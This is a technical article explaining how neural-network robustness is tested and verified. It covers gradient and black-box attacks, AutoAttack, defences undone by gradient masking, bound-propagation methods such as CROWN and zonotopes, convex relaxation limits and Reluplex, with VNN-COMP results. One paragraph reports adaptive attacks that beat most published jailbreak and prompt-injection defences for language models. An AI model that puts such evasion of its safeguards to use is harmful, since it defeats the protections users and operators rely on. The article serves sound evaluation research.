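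More steps and restarts can only help, but each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. Madry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around individual images and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that no gradient-based attack was likely to do much better. This is good evidence about gradient attacks on those networks, but it cannot rule out a small region of counterexamples that no starting point leads to.

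Two benchmarks in the VNN-COMP 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues show how much the effort put into a search matters. One, which uses vision transformers (a type of image classifier), excludes every image on which PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts found a counterexample. No competing tool found one in the remaining 200 instances. For the other, a power-grid benchmark, the developers tuned the radius and thresholds until what they call simple PGD no longer found counterexamples. Three competing tools then each found counterexamples in six of its 69 instances. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its developers deliberately hid from PGD, and the competition's PGD baseline found none.

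### Searching without gradients

PGD also fails if the gradient exists but doesn't indicate which way to change the input. In an extreme case, the network's neurons output only +1 or −1, so their slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. VNN-COMP has a benchmark of 45 instances that uses traffic-sign classifiers of this kind. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 instances, another tool in 22, a third in one, and the other tools in none.

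A black-box attack does not use slopes. On the toy network, trying random corners of the square is enough, because two of the four are counterexamples. For real networks, there are three common approaches. An attacker can build adversarial examples on a different network and hope they also fool the target, which Yuan and colleagues describe as the way to attack commercial services whose weights are secret. An attacker can also change the input at random and keep each change that lowers the margin. If the service returns only a label, an attacker can search along the boundary where the label flips.

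SobolBox, by Sarthak Das, is a black-box tool that searches for inputs that violate a specification. It first evaluates the network at the points of a Sobol sequence, which cover the input box more evenly than random points do. If none violates the specification, it takes the points with the most extreme outputs and refines them with two optimisers, one that searches the whole box and one that improves a single point. It then searches around the best points with a method that needs only labels. The Sobol sequence it uses supports at most 21,201 input values, and SobolBox returns "unknown" for larger inputs.

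SuperSimple attacks with PGD, so the two tools allow a rough comparison. These are the numbers of instances in which each found a counterexample in 2026:

| Benchmark | Input values | Best tool | SuperSimple (PGD) | SobolBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 47 | 38 | 42 |
| Logic puzzles (SAT ReLU) | 2–100 | 50 | 34 | 49 |
| Power grids | 22–402 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 662 | 662 | 203 |

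The black-box search did better on the five inputs of ACAS Xu, where a few thousand points cover the box reasonably well. It also did better on the power grids, whose developers had tuned the instances against PGD. In SAT ReLU, each network encodes a logical formula and accepts only inputs that are exactly 0 or 1. SobolBox has a special mode for such problems that rounds its samples. (The organisers counted 14 further answers by SuperSimple on this benchmark as incorrect, so its 34 may understate what PGD can find there.)

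On safeNLP the result is reversed. PGD found every known counterexample, while SobolBox found fewer than a third. SobolBox relies on covering the box, which is already hard with thirty inputs, although the limit of 20 seconds per instance may also have hurt its results. For images with thousands of values, gradients are usually the only practical guide, and black-box search is mainly useful for checking that the gradients are not misleading.

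### AutoAttack and the figures that researchers report

All these settings leave room for a weak test, whether through carelessness or through wishful thinking. Croce and Hein (2020) wrote AutoAttack to remove the choices. Their paper, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- PGD with cross-entropy and an automatic step size, which starts large and halves whenever progress stalls. After each cut the attack resumes from the best point so far.
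- The same method with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. It divides the reversed margin by the gap between the highest and the third-highest score.
- FAB, which looks for the nearest point where the label changes instead of the lowest margin in a fixed region.
- Square Attack, a black-box method that changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help.

For the cat photograph with scores of 4.1, 3.0 and −1, the second loss is −1.1 divided by 5.1, or about −0.22. Multiplying the scores by 100 does not change it, so the rescaling that stops a cross-entropy attack does not stop an attack that uses this loss. An image counts towards the empirical robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from recent papers. In all cases but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported,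 often by more than ten percentage points.

Researchers now commonly report accuracy under AutoAttack at a standard radius, and the leaderboard RobustBench, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues started in 2020, ranks networks by this accuracy. The usual test is CIFAR-10 with an L∞ radius of 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% on this test, about three points above the previous best. The best classifiers get close to 100% on unattacked CIFAR-10 images. From a small study with human labellers, they estimated that people would also level off near 90% under attack, because some of the attacked images no longer show their original class, so the labelling problem from the previous section arises even at this radius.

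That 74% is an upper bound on robust accuracy. For comparison, the report by Ladner and colleagues lists two recent CIFAR-10 networks trained to be easy to verify at the same radius, and the higher of their certified accuracies is 35.49%. The 74% and 35.49% figures come from different networks, so the gap between them does not measure how much either bound could improve.

### Defences that passed weak attacks

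Defensive distillation was one of many defences that only looked robust. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand white-box attacks, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the counterexamples. The researchers broke six of these completely and the other partly.

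Suppose someone defends the toy network by rounding both inputs to the nearest tenth before the first layer. A tiny change to an input now usually changes nothing, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD fails from almost every start. Measured robustness rises sharply, but rounding leaves the counterexample (0.6, 0) unchanged, and its margin is still −0.2. The attacker can break the defence by keeping the rounding when computing the scores and ignoring it when computing the gradient. From (0.23, 0.04), which rounds to (0.2, 0), the gradient is (2, 0) again, and two steps of 0.2 reach a counterexample. Athalye and colleagues used this approach against defences that contain a step without a useful gradient. Against defences that add randomness, they averaged the gradient over many runs.

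A reported robustness figure is suspect if a single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one, if a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, or if an attack still fails when the radius becomes very large. For example, when pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the L∞ region of radius 0.5 around every image contains the uniform grey image. The network gives that grey image only one label, so if an attack at this radius fails on correctly classified images of two different classes, it has missed a counterexample for at least one of them.

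These findings made adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the particular defence, the expected standard. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they examined from leading conferences, even though the developers of each had tried adaptive attacks on their own work. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

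That conclusion limits what AutoAttack can establish, and later cases support it. "Ensemble everything everywhere" (2024) reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255 for a defence that combines a network's internal layers at several noisy resolutions. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) showed that the defence's randomness and its way of combining layers masked the gradients. In their implementation, adaptive attacks reduced the robust accuracy from 62% to 4%. RobustBench tries to limit such cases by excluding networks that use randomness, have zero gradients in general or solve an optimisation problem for each input, and by accepting results from stronger external attacks.

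The same pattern has appeared with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes adaptive attacks on twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, which are inputs that make a model ignore its restrictions or its user's instructions. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Evaluation practice has improved in that a fixed, strong ensemble of attacks now sets a minimum standard. Beyond that, how much to trust a reported figure still depends on how hard somebody tried to break the particular defence.

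### Measuring attacks against the exact answer

Measuring how good an attack is requires knowing the right answer. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz, Barrett and Dill, 2017) uses a verifier to search for the exact distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. An attack gives a first estimate, which may be too large. Reluplex, the complete verifier from the ACAS Xu study, then decides whether any adversarial example exists within a smaller radius, and each answer narrows the range of possible distances.

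On the toy network, an attack finds a counterexample at (0.6, 0), so the nearest one is at most 0.6 away. A verifier then proves the claim at 0.3 and 0.45, finds a counterexample at 0.525, and proves the claim at 0.4875. These four queries show that the distance to the nearest counterexample is between 0.4875 and 0.525, and the true value is 0.5. An attack that stopped at 0.525 would overestimate this distance by 5%.

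Carlini and colleagues used a complete verifier to find the distance to the nearest adversarial example for a small network on MNIST digits. The strong iterative attack they tested usually came close to this proven minimum but did not always reach it. They also found that adversarial training increased the minimum distance by a factor of 4.2. If they had measured this with an attack alone, the increase could have been due to gradient masking. The proof rules that out for the images tested, because no later attack can find an adversarial example closer than the proven minimum. The verifier must finish several times per image, so the method works only on small networks. An attack's good results on them are weak evidence about how it performs on large ones.

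### Treating a failed search as a proof

SobolBox answers "unsat", meaning that the claim is true, when the extremes its search finds do not break the condition. The lowest margin among those extremes is only an upper bound on the true minimum, so the search can miss a counterexample. *BoxRL-NNV* (Das, 2025) tests an earlier tool, which uses the same approach with a different sampling method, on part of ACAS Xu. SobolBox's entry in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) warns that the tool's "unsat" answers are unsound.

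In 2026 it matched the leading complete tools on all 60 instances of LinearizeNN, the taxiing controller, and on all 32 of TLL, a set of networks with a special lattice structure. Both benchmarks suit it, however, partly because their networks have only four and two inputs, respectively. In LinearizeNN the property holds in 59 of the 60 instances, so a program that always answered "unsat" would have made only one mistake. In TLL the developers drew each output threshold at random using sampled outputs, so it will often be far from the true extremes.

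The third benchmark, cGAN, has only five inputs, but its networks have up to 68 million parameters. SobolBox answered all 21 instances. The organisers accepted nine "verified" and ten "falsified" answers and counted the other two as incorrect. Each correct answer earned 10 points and each incorrect one lost 150, so SobolBox ended at −110 points and received a benchmark score of zero, although it had solved as many instances as the tool in third place.

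Ladner and colleagues count wrong verdicts together with missing counterexamples, so the penalty alone does not show which kind of error SobolBox made, but the other results nearly settle it. Two leading tools each found counterexamples in twelve instances, which leaves nine where the property appears to hold. These must be the nine that SobolBox verified, because a valid counterexample from another tool would have turned any of them into a penalty. Its two incorrect answers were therefore on instances that have counterexamples. It could have submitted invalid counterexamples for them, but it runs the network on every candidate, so it more likely missed both and answered "unsat".

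On that reading, two of its eleven "unsat" answers on cGAN were false. It gave 195 "unsat" answers on the other benchmarks, and the organisers penalised none of them. Nothing in the output distinguished the two false answers from the others, and they were discovered only because other tools found the counterexamples.

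## How to prove a property by bounding the outputs

A verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole region by replacing the network with a relaxation, a simpler description that allows every output the network can produce in that region and usually some it can't. It then finds the lowest margin the relaxation allows. If that margin is above zero, the network's margin is above zero everywhere in the region, and the verifier returns "verified".

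If the lower bound on the margin is zero or less, the property remains undecided. A real input may have that low margin, which would make it a counterexample, or the low margin may exist only in the relaxation. Methods that compute one such bound and stop are therefore incomplete, but they are fast, and many complete verifiers use them as a subroutine.

### Intervals

The simplest method is interval bound propagation. It works forwards from the input and keeps a lower and an upper limit for each value in the network. Take a neuron that computes z = b + w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ, where each vᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. The sum is lowest when every value with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every value with a negative weight is at its upper limit. It is highest in the opposite case. If w⁺ stands for max(w, 0) and w⁻ for min(w, 0), the limits of z are

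**l = b + Σ (wᵢ⁺lᵢ + wᵢ⁻uᵢ)** and **u = b + Σ (wᵢ⁺uᵢ + wᵢ⁻lᵢ)**

ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so if a neuron's input lies between l and u, its output lies between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). These become the bounds on the next layer's inputs.

On the toy network, x₁ and x₂ lie between −ε and ε, so z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2ε and 2ε. Each ReLU then outputs at most 2ε, so the margin 1 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) is at least 1 − 4ε. This proves the claim for every ε below 0.25, although the claim is true up to 0.5.

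The bound is loose because it assumes that both neurons can output 2ε at once, but z₁ reaches 2ε only at the corner (ε, ε), where z₂ is zero. The interval method ignores the fact that both values depend on the same inputs. In an extreme case, a neuron that subtracts a value from itself always outputs zero, but if the value ranges from 0 to 1, the interval method gives a range of −1 to 1. These errors feed into the bounds of the next layer, so they tend to grow with depth.

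### The triangle relaxation

A tighter method keeps track of how each neuron's output depends on its input. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the neuron outputs z, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs zero. In both cases the neuron is called stable, because it is linear throughout the region. Only unstable neurons, with l < 0 < u, need a relaxation.

The graph of an unstable ReLU runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). The straight line between its two ends has slope u/(u − l), and because the graph bends upwards, it never rises above that line. The output r = ReLU(z) therefore satisfies

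**r ≥ 0, r ≥ z and r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)**

These three inequalities enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). For l = −1 and u = 3, the upper line is 0.75(z + 1). The error is largest at z = 0, where the line allows an output of 0.75 although the true output is 0. A narrower range gives a smaller triangle, so the quality of the method depends on how tight the limits l and u are.

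According to *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025), the triangle is the unique strongest convex description of the ReLU when only the limits l and u are available. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Convex sets suit verifiers because finding the lowest value of a linear function over them is usually much easier than over non-convex sets.

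All the constraints are now linear, because the network's weighted sums are linear equations and the sides of the triangles are linear inequalities. Finding the lowest margin that satisfies them is a linear program (LP), a standard problem with reliable solvers. But for a large network, the LPs take a lot of computation, because finding the best limits for each hidden neuron requires solving two more LPs, one for l and one for u.

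### Passing linear bounds backwards

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, needs no LP solver. It uses only one line above and one line below each ReLU, and removes the ReLUs by substitution, starting from the output:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer, plus a constant.
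2. Replace each unstable neuron's output by a line. If its weight in the sum is negative, use the upper line u(z − l)/(u − l). If the weight is positive, use a lower line αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1. Stable neurons need no line, since their output is exactly z or 0.
3. Replace each z by its weighted sum of the values in the layer before.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs are left.

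The sign matters in step 2 because a lower bound must never exceed the true margin. If a neuron's output reduces the margin, we assume the output is as large as the relaxation permits.

The result has the form margin ≥ w·x + c, valid for every x in the region. The lowest value of this linear function has a simple formula. For an L∞ region of radius ε around x₀, it is

**w·x₀ + c − ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)**

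and for an L2 region, the length of w takes the place of the sum in brackets.

On the toy network, l = −2ε and u = 2ε, so the upper line for each neuron is z/2 + ε. Both neurons have a negative weight in the margin, which gives

margin = 1 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂)
≥ 1 − (z₁/2 + ε) − (z₂/2 + ε)
= 1 − 2ε − (z₁ + z₂)/2
= 1 − 2ε − x₁
≥ 1 − 3ε

In the fourth line x₂ cancels, because z₁ contains +x₂ and z₂ contains −x₂. The interval method misses this cancellation because it converts z₁ and z₂ to numbers before combining them. The new bound proves the claim for every ε below 1/3:

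| ε | Interval bound (1 − 4ε) | Triangle bound (1 − 3ε) | True lowest margin (1 − 2ε) | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | true, and both bounds prove it |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | true, and only the triangle bound proves it |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | true, but neither bound proves it |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | −0.8 | −0.2 | false |

Both bounds are negative at 0.4 and at 0.6, although the claim is true at 0.4 and false at 0.6. An attack disproves the claim at 0.6 by finding a counterexample. At 0.4 no counterexample exists, so the attack and the bounds together leave the claim undecided.

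The same procedure gives the limits l and u of a hidden neuron if it starts at that neuron instead of at the margin. Suppose the toy network had another layer, with a neuron whose input is ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) − 1. At ε = 0.3, intervals give this input an upper limit of 0.2, so the neuron would count as unstable and need its own triangle. The backward pass gives an upper limit of −0.1, so the neuron always outputs zero.

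Starting a pass from every neuron takes time that grows as m²n³ for a network with m layers of n neurons. This is polynomial, while exact methods can take exponential time. Zhang and colleagues report computing bounds for networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. They compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, then the leading fast method, by the largest radius each could prove around a test image against one randomly chosen wrong label. On the big networks, CROWN's radii were 19% to 26% larger and took up to about twice as long to compute. The radii were still small, averaging 0.00169 in the L∞ norm on a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons. If pixel values span a range of 1, that is less than half of one brightness level in a digital image.

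### Tuning the slopes

CROWN improves on Fast-Lin by choosing the lower line differently. Any line αz with α from 0 to 1 is a valid lower bound, since it is never above the ReLU. Fast-Lin always makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. CROWN sets α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

The smallest area for each neuron doesn't always give the best bound on the margin. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 0.5 and the margin

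ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 0.3

The network's lowest output is 0.3, at x = 0. The first ReLU's input range extends further below zero than above, so CROWN's rule gives its lower bound a slope of 0. The other ReLU's input range extends further above zero, so its lower bound gets a slope of 1. The resulting lower bound on the output is −x + 0.3, which falls to −0.2 at x = 0.5, so it doesn't settle the claim.

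α-CROWN, from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, treats the slopes as adjustable numbers and improves them by gradient ascent. In the example, slopes α₁ and α₂ give the bound (α₁ − α₂)x + 0.3. Starting from (0, 1), where the bound is lowest at x = 0.5, raising α₁ improves the bound at a rate of 0.5, and raising α₂ worsens it at the same rate. One step of size 1 leads to (0.5, 0.5). The terms in x now cancel and the bound is 0.3, which is exact. Every combination of slopes between 0 and 1 is valid, so stopping the optimisation early costs tightness but never soundness.

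On the toy network the slopes make no difference, because both ReLUs reduce the margin and only their upper lines enter the calculation.

With the same limits l and u for all neurons, the best slopes give the same bound as the LP, though gradient ascent may not reach them. Xu and colleagues found that α-CROWN can still give tighter bounds than the LPs that earlier verifiers used, because those verifiers computed l and u once, by a quick method, and then kept them fixed. In α-CROWN, tuning the slopes in early layers can also tighten the limits in later ones. If the example margin above were instead the input of a neuron in a deeper layer, tuning would raise its lower limit from −0.2 to 0.3, which would make the neuron stable and remove its triangle. In a case that Xu and colleagues plot, the LP bound is much tighter than the untuned linear bounds, but α-CROWN's bound soon becomes tighter than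 the LP's. The computation also runs on a graphics processor, where they report that it is one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving an LP.

The same idea works for networks with other nonlinear functions. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) also optimises the parameters of all the lines together, because the lines that are best for each neuron may not give the best final bound. α,β-CROWN combines α-CROWN with splitting, using the method from *Beta-CROWN* (2021) to include the conditions that splitting adds.

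### Zonotopes

A zonotope stores each value as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols, each of which can be anything from −1 to 1. In the toy network, x₁ = εe₁ and x₂ = εe₂, so z₁ = εe₁ + εe₂ and z₂ = εe₁ − εe₂. Sharing the symbols preserves the relation between z₁ and z₂ that intervals lose. An unstable ReLU adds one new symbol. Its output is then somewhere between the upper line of the triangle and a parallel line through the origin, which for the toy network means between z/2 and z/2 + ε:

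ReLU(z₁) = z₁/2 + ε/2 + (ε/2)e₃

and likewise for z₂ with a symbol e₄. The margin becomes 1 − ε − εe₁ − (ε/2)e₃ − (ε/2)e₄, and its lowest value is 1 − 3ε, the same as CROWN's.

Zonotopes pass forwards through the network once, giving limits for every neuron along the way. They use the same lines as Fast-Lin. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) notes that methods free to choose the lower slope give better results, though this is not true in every case. In the one-input example, the zonotope's parallel lines have slopes 1/3 and 2/3 and give a bound of about 0.13. This proves the claim, whereas CROWN's slope rule failed to prove it before tuning.

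### The convex relaxation barrier

Choosing better lines cannot raise the toy network's bound above 1 − 3ε. At the input (ε, 0), z₁ = z₂ = ε, and each ReLU in the real network outputs ε, but the triangle allows 1.5ε. The point (ε, 1.5ε) lies three quarters of the way along the straight segment from (−2ε, 0) to (2ε, 2ε). Both ends of this segment are on the ReLU's graph, so every convex set that contains the graph also contains the point, whether its boundary is made of lines or curves. If each neuron can be at this point independently of the other, the margin is 1 − 1.5ε − 1.5ε = 1 − 3ε.

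Salman and colleagues proved that the same ceiling applies to a large family of verifiers, those that relax each nonlinear function separately, given limits on its inputs. This family includes CROWN, Fast-Lin, the zonotope methods and the other LP-based verifiers of the time. Some researchers had tried to avoid the relaxation by working with the dual of the original problem, an alternative formulation in which every candidate solution gives a lower bound. Salman and colleagues showed that for ReLU networks this approach has the same ceiling.

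They then measured how much the ceiling matters. For each network they solved an LP for both limits of every hidden neuron, and another for the margin against each wrong class, so that the result was the best any method in the family could achieve. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and used more than 22 years of processor time. The comparisons were a fast method from the same family, the PGD attack and an exact solver with a limit of one hour. The table converts some of their error rates into accuracies, for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons:

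| Training | L∞ radius | Survived PGD | Proved by exact solver | Proved by best LP | Proved by fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.03 | 80% | 51% | 34% | 24% |
| adversarial | 0.1 | 84% | 66% | 38% | 29% |
| for tight bounds | 0.1 | 87% | 86% | 83% | 82% |

For the adversarially trained network, the exact solver proved 66% of the test images robust, while the best LP proved only 38%. The relaxation causes this gap, about 27 percentage points before rounding, because those images are robust. The best LP needed heavy computation but proved less than ten points more than the fast method. For the network that the team trained to have tight bounds, the relaxation lowered the proved share by only about three points, so its effect depends heavily on the network.

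A further experiment compared radii instead, using ten images per dataset. On MNIST, for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the largest radius within which these methods could prove robustness was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distance at which PGD found an adversarial example. On CIFAR-10 the factor was 1.5 to 2. These factors may overstate how loose the bounds are, since PGD can miss closer adversarial examples.

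α-CROWN remains under this ceiling too. It surpasses LPs that use loose limits, but the LPs in this study used the tightest limits that relaxing neurons one at a time can give.

### Relaxing neurons together

A relaxation that takes both neurons of the toy network together can add the constraint

ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) ≤ 2ε

which holds everywhere in the square and excludes the point that caused the trouble. The bound rises to 1 − 2ε, the true minimum, and the claim at ε = 0.4 now has a proof.

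k-ReLU (2019) derives constraints of this kind for groups of up to k unstable neurons. This can take a lot of computation, since k neurons can be on or off in up to 2ᵏ combinations and a layer contains many possible groups. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) therefore applies joint bounds only to a few chosen neurons. Ladner and colleagues list two related methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, among the components of α,β-CROWN. Both add cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that remove part of the relaxation without removing anything the network can do.

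A verifier can also tighten the relaxation of a single neuron if it uses the neuron's individual inputs and not just the range of their sum. On the toy network,

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ x₂ + ε and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ −x₂ + ε

because x₁ is at most ε and neither right-hand side is ever negative. Adding the two gives 2ε, so the bound is again 1 − 2ε. The point at which each ReLU outputs 1.5ε is no longer available, because at the input (ε, 0) both inequalities limit the output to ε. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops relaxations of this type. On a set of standard test networks, its fast algorithm did better than the strongest method that the barrier permits. The barrier therefore applies to methods that reduce each neuron's inputs to a range for z, and relaxing neurons one at a time isn't by itself the limitation.

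Using the shape of the input region can also tighten the bound. If the toy network's region is an L2 ball of radius ε instead of a square, the pair (z₁, z₂) lies in a disc of radius √2·ε. Bounding each ReLU with its own triangle treats this disc as a square and gives a bound of about 1 − 2.41ε. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) derives its linear bound from the disc instead. For a sum of two ReLUs like this one, that reduces the constant error from √2·ε to ε, and the final bound of 1 − 2ε is again exact. For n neurons, this kind of bound improves by a factor of at most √n, which can be large in wide layers.

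### What joint relaxation cannot do

If a verifier relaxes a whole layer of neurons together, its bound is exact for any network with one hidden layer, because the margin is a linear function of that layer's outputs. This takes a lot of computation, so some researchers have recently looked for exact relaxations that take less. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) proves that one such relaxation, based on sums of squares, is exact for networks in which the neurons that share an input form separate pairs.

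With more layers, even unlimited effort on each layer is not enough. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give a small network that shows why. It has two inputs between −1 and 1, and its first hidden layer outputs

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

The remaining layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, and the margin is this value minus 0.5. When u₁ and u₂ are both positive, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. From this one can work out that the lowest margin is 0.5, so the claim is true. But the input (−1, −1) gives (u₁, u₂) = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both pairs also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the margin would be −0.5. A verifier that passes a convex set from the first layer to the rest therefore can't prove the claim, however many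 neurons it analyzes together.

Scaling up the last layer's weights can make the error arbitrarily large. Relaxing several consecutive layers together solves this example but not the general problem. Mao and colleagues prove that if a method relaxes any fixed fraction of the layers at a time, even 99%, there is a network on which its error exceeds any chosen amount. They call this limit the universal convex barrier. Their construction separates the two parts of the network with layers that copy their input, adding enough of them that no group of layers relaxed together spans both parts. Only a relaxation of the whole network at once is always exact. They have formalised their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

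Joint relaxation still has an advantage in principle. For inputs between 0 and 1, the function max(x₁, x₂) is at most 1. When it is written as the network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, while a relaxation that considers the ReLU together with x₂ gives exactly 1. Earlier work cited by Mao and colleagues shows that no other way of writing the function as a ReLU network makes the triangle relaxation exact. Mao and colleagues prove that every network has an equivalent version that layer-by-layer joint relaxation bounds exactly, but their construction adds layers that clip the outputs to their true range, so building it requires already knowing the range that the verifier is supposed to compute.

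Relaxing the whole network at once is possible, but it is computationally demanding for a different reason. *(DNN)²* (2026) starts from an exact convex formulation that covers all layers, known as a completely positive program. The barrier doesn't apply to this formulation because it treats the network as a whole. No efficient way to solve such programs in general is known, so *(DNN)²* relaxes the formulation to two conditions that are easier to check, both on a table of products between pairs of values in the network. A network with 10,000 neurons has about 50 million such pairs, so the method works with a compressed version of the table. Its bounds matched the exact answer on 95% of the test instances. That comparison is possible only where an exact solver can finish, so it provides little evidence about how the method performs on larger networks.

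## How to decide the cases that bounds leave open

At ε = 0.4 the claim about the toy network is true, but an attack cannot show this, and bounds that relax each neuron separately reach only −0.2. Complete verifiers settle such cases by dividing the problem into smaller ones that are easier to bound or solve exactly. They can divide the input region or the possible states of the network's neurons.

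### A finite search: DLV

DLV, the 2016 verifier of Huang and colleagues, replaces the region with a finite set of points and checks them all. Starting from the test image, it moves from point to point by "manipulations", small changes of kinds the user allows, such as shifting one pixel value by a fixed amount. It follows every path until the next step would leave the region. If the predicted class changes anywhere along a path, DLV has found a counterexample. The search uses Z3, an SMT solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once.

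A finite search covers the whole region only if no change of class is hidden between neighbouring points. Huang and colleagues therefore require "minimal" manipulations. A step is minimal if finer steps could not lead through an intermediate point whose class differs from the class at both ends. In the earlier example, the margin ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.5 is 0.5 at both ends of the interval from −1 to 1, so checking only the ends misses the change of class between them. The step from 1 to −1 is not minimal, because it can be split at 0, where the margin is −0.5.

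For digital images, one brightness level is a natural smallest step, but there are far too many combinations of such steps to try them all. DLV therefore searches in the hidden layers. For each layer, it takes a region of possible outputs, applies manipulations within it, and checks which class the rest of the network computes. Huang and colleagues justify this by the common view that deeper layers separate the classes more cleanly. They show that carrying the analysis from layer to layer is sound, and that it is complete if the manipulations are minimal.

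The condition that each step be minimal is harder to satisfy in a hidden layer than in an image. Hidden values are real numbers with no natural smallest step, so whether a chosen step is minimal depends on the network. DLV's guarantee also covers only the manipulations that the user chose, whereas Reluplex covers every real-valued input in the region.

### Reluplex and the hardness of the problem

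Reluplex relies on each ReLU having only two linear pieces. If we know whether each neuron's input is positive or negative, the network is a linear function, and we can search for a counterexample by solving a linear program. The toy network has four such on/off patterns. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so if all of them were unstable, it could have up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) patterns, far too many to solve a linear program for each.

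Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to avoid most of these cases. Each neuron gets two variables, one for its input z and one for its output r, and at first nothing forces r to equal ReLU(z). The procedure then works as follows:

1. Find values for all variables that satisfy the linear conditions.
2. Look for a neuron whose r differs from ReLU(z). If there is none, the values describe a real counterexample.
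3. Change r or z so that the pair fits, then adjust the other variables to restore any linear condition this has broken.
4. If the same neuron has needed too many repairs, split the problem into the case z ≥ 0, where r = z, and the case z ≤ 0, where r = 0.

On the toy network at ε = 0.4, a counterexample would need r₁ + r₂ ≥ 1. The values x₁ = x₂ = 0, r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 0 satisfy this inequality, but they make z₁ = 0, so r₁ should also be 0. Lowering r₁ to 0 breaks the inequality, and z₁ can't be raised to 1 because it is at most 0.8. Other repairs also fail. Once the procedure has split both neurons, r₁ + r₂ is at most 0.8 in every case, so no counterexample exists.

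The advantage is that many neurons never need a split. Marabou, which has replaced Reluplex, keeps this lazy approach. It also deduces facts about the neurons that simplify them before splitting into cases, according to *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025).

Katz, Barrett and colleagues, who developed Reluplex, also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because, given the right on/off pattern, a computer can quickly confirm that a counterexample exists by solving one linear program. They proved it is hard by showing that a verifier could solve 3-SAT, a famously hard problem. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes every clause in a list true, where a clause is a statement such as "p or q or not s".

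To turn a formula into a network, let each input be a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. One neuron is enough for the clause above:

**1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − s))**

This is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up these values, and the sum reaches the number of clauses only if all of them are true. The inputs must also be exactly 0 or 1. Otherwise, setting p and q to 0.5 would satisfy all of "p or q", "p or not q", "not p or q" and "not p or not q", although no true-or-false choice does. The specification can enforce this by requiring ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) to be zero for every variable x, because between 0 and 1 that expression is zero only at the two ends.

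A counterexample to the claim "no input satisfies these conditions" is then exactly a solution of the formula. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on 3-SAT, and on thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists.

This result is about the worst case and does not predict how long verifying a given network will take. The SAT ReLU benchmark in VNN-COMP consists of networks built in this way from random formulas, half of them solvable, with up to 100 variables. Four tools decided all 100 instances correctly in 2026.

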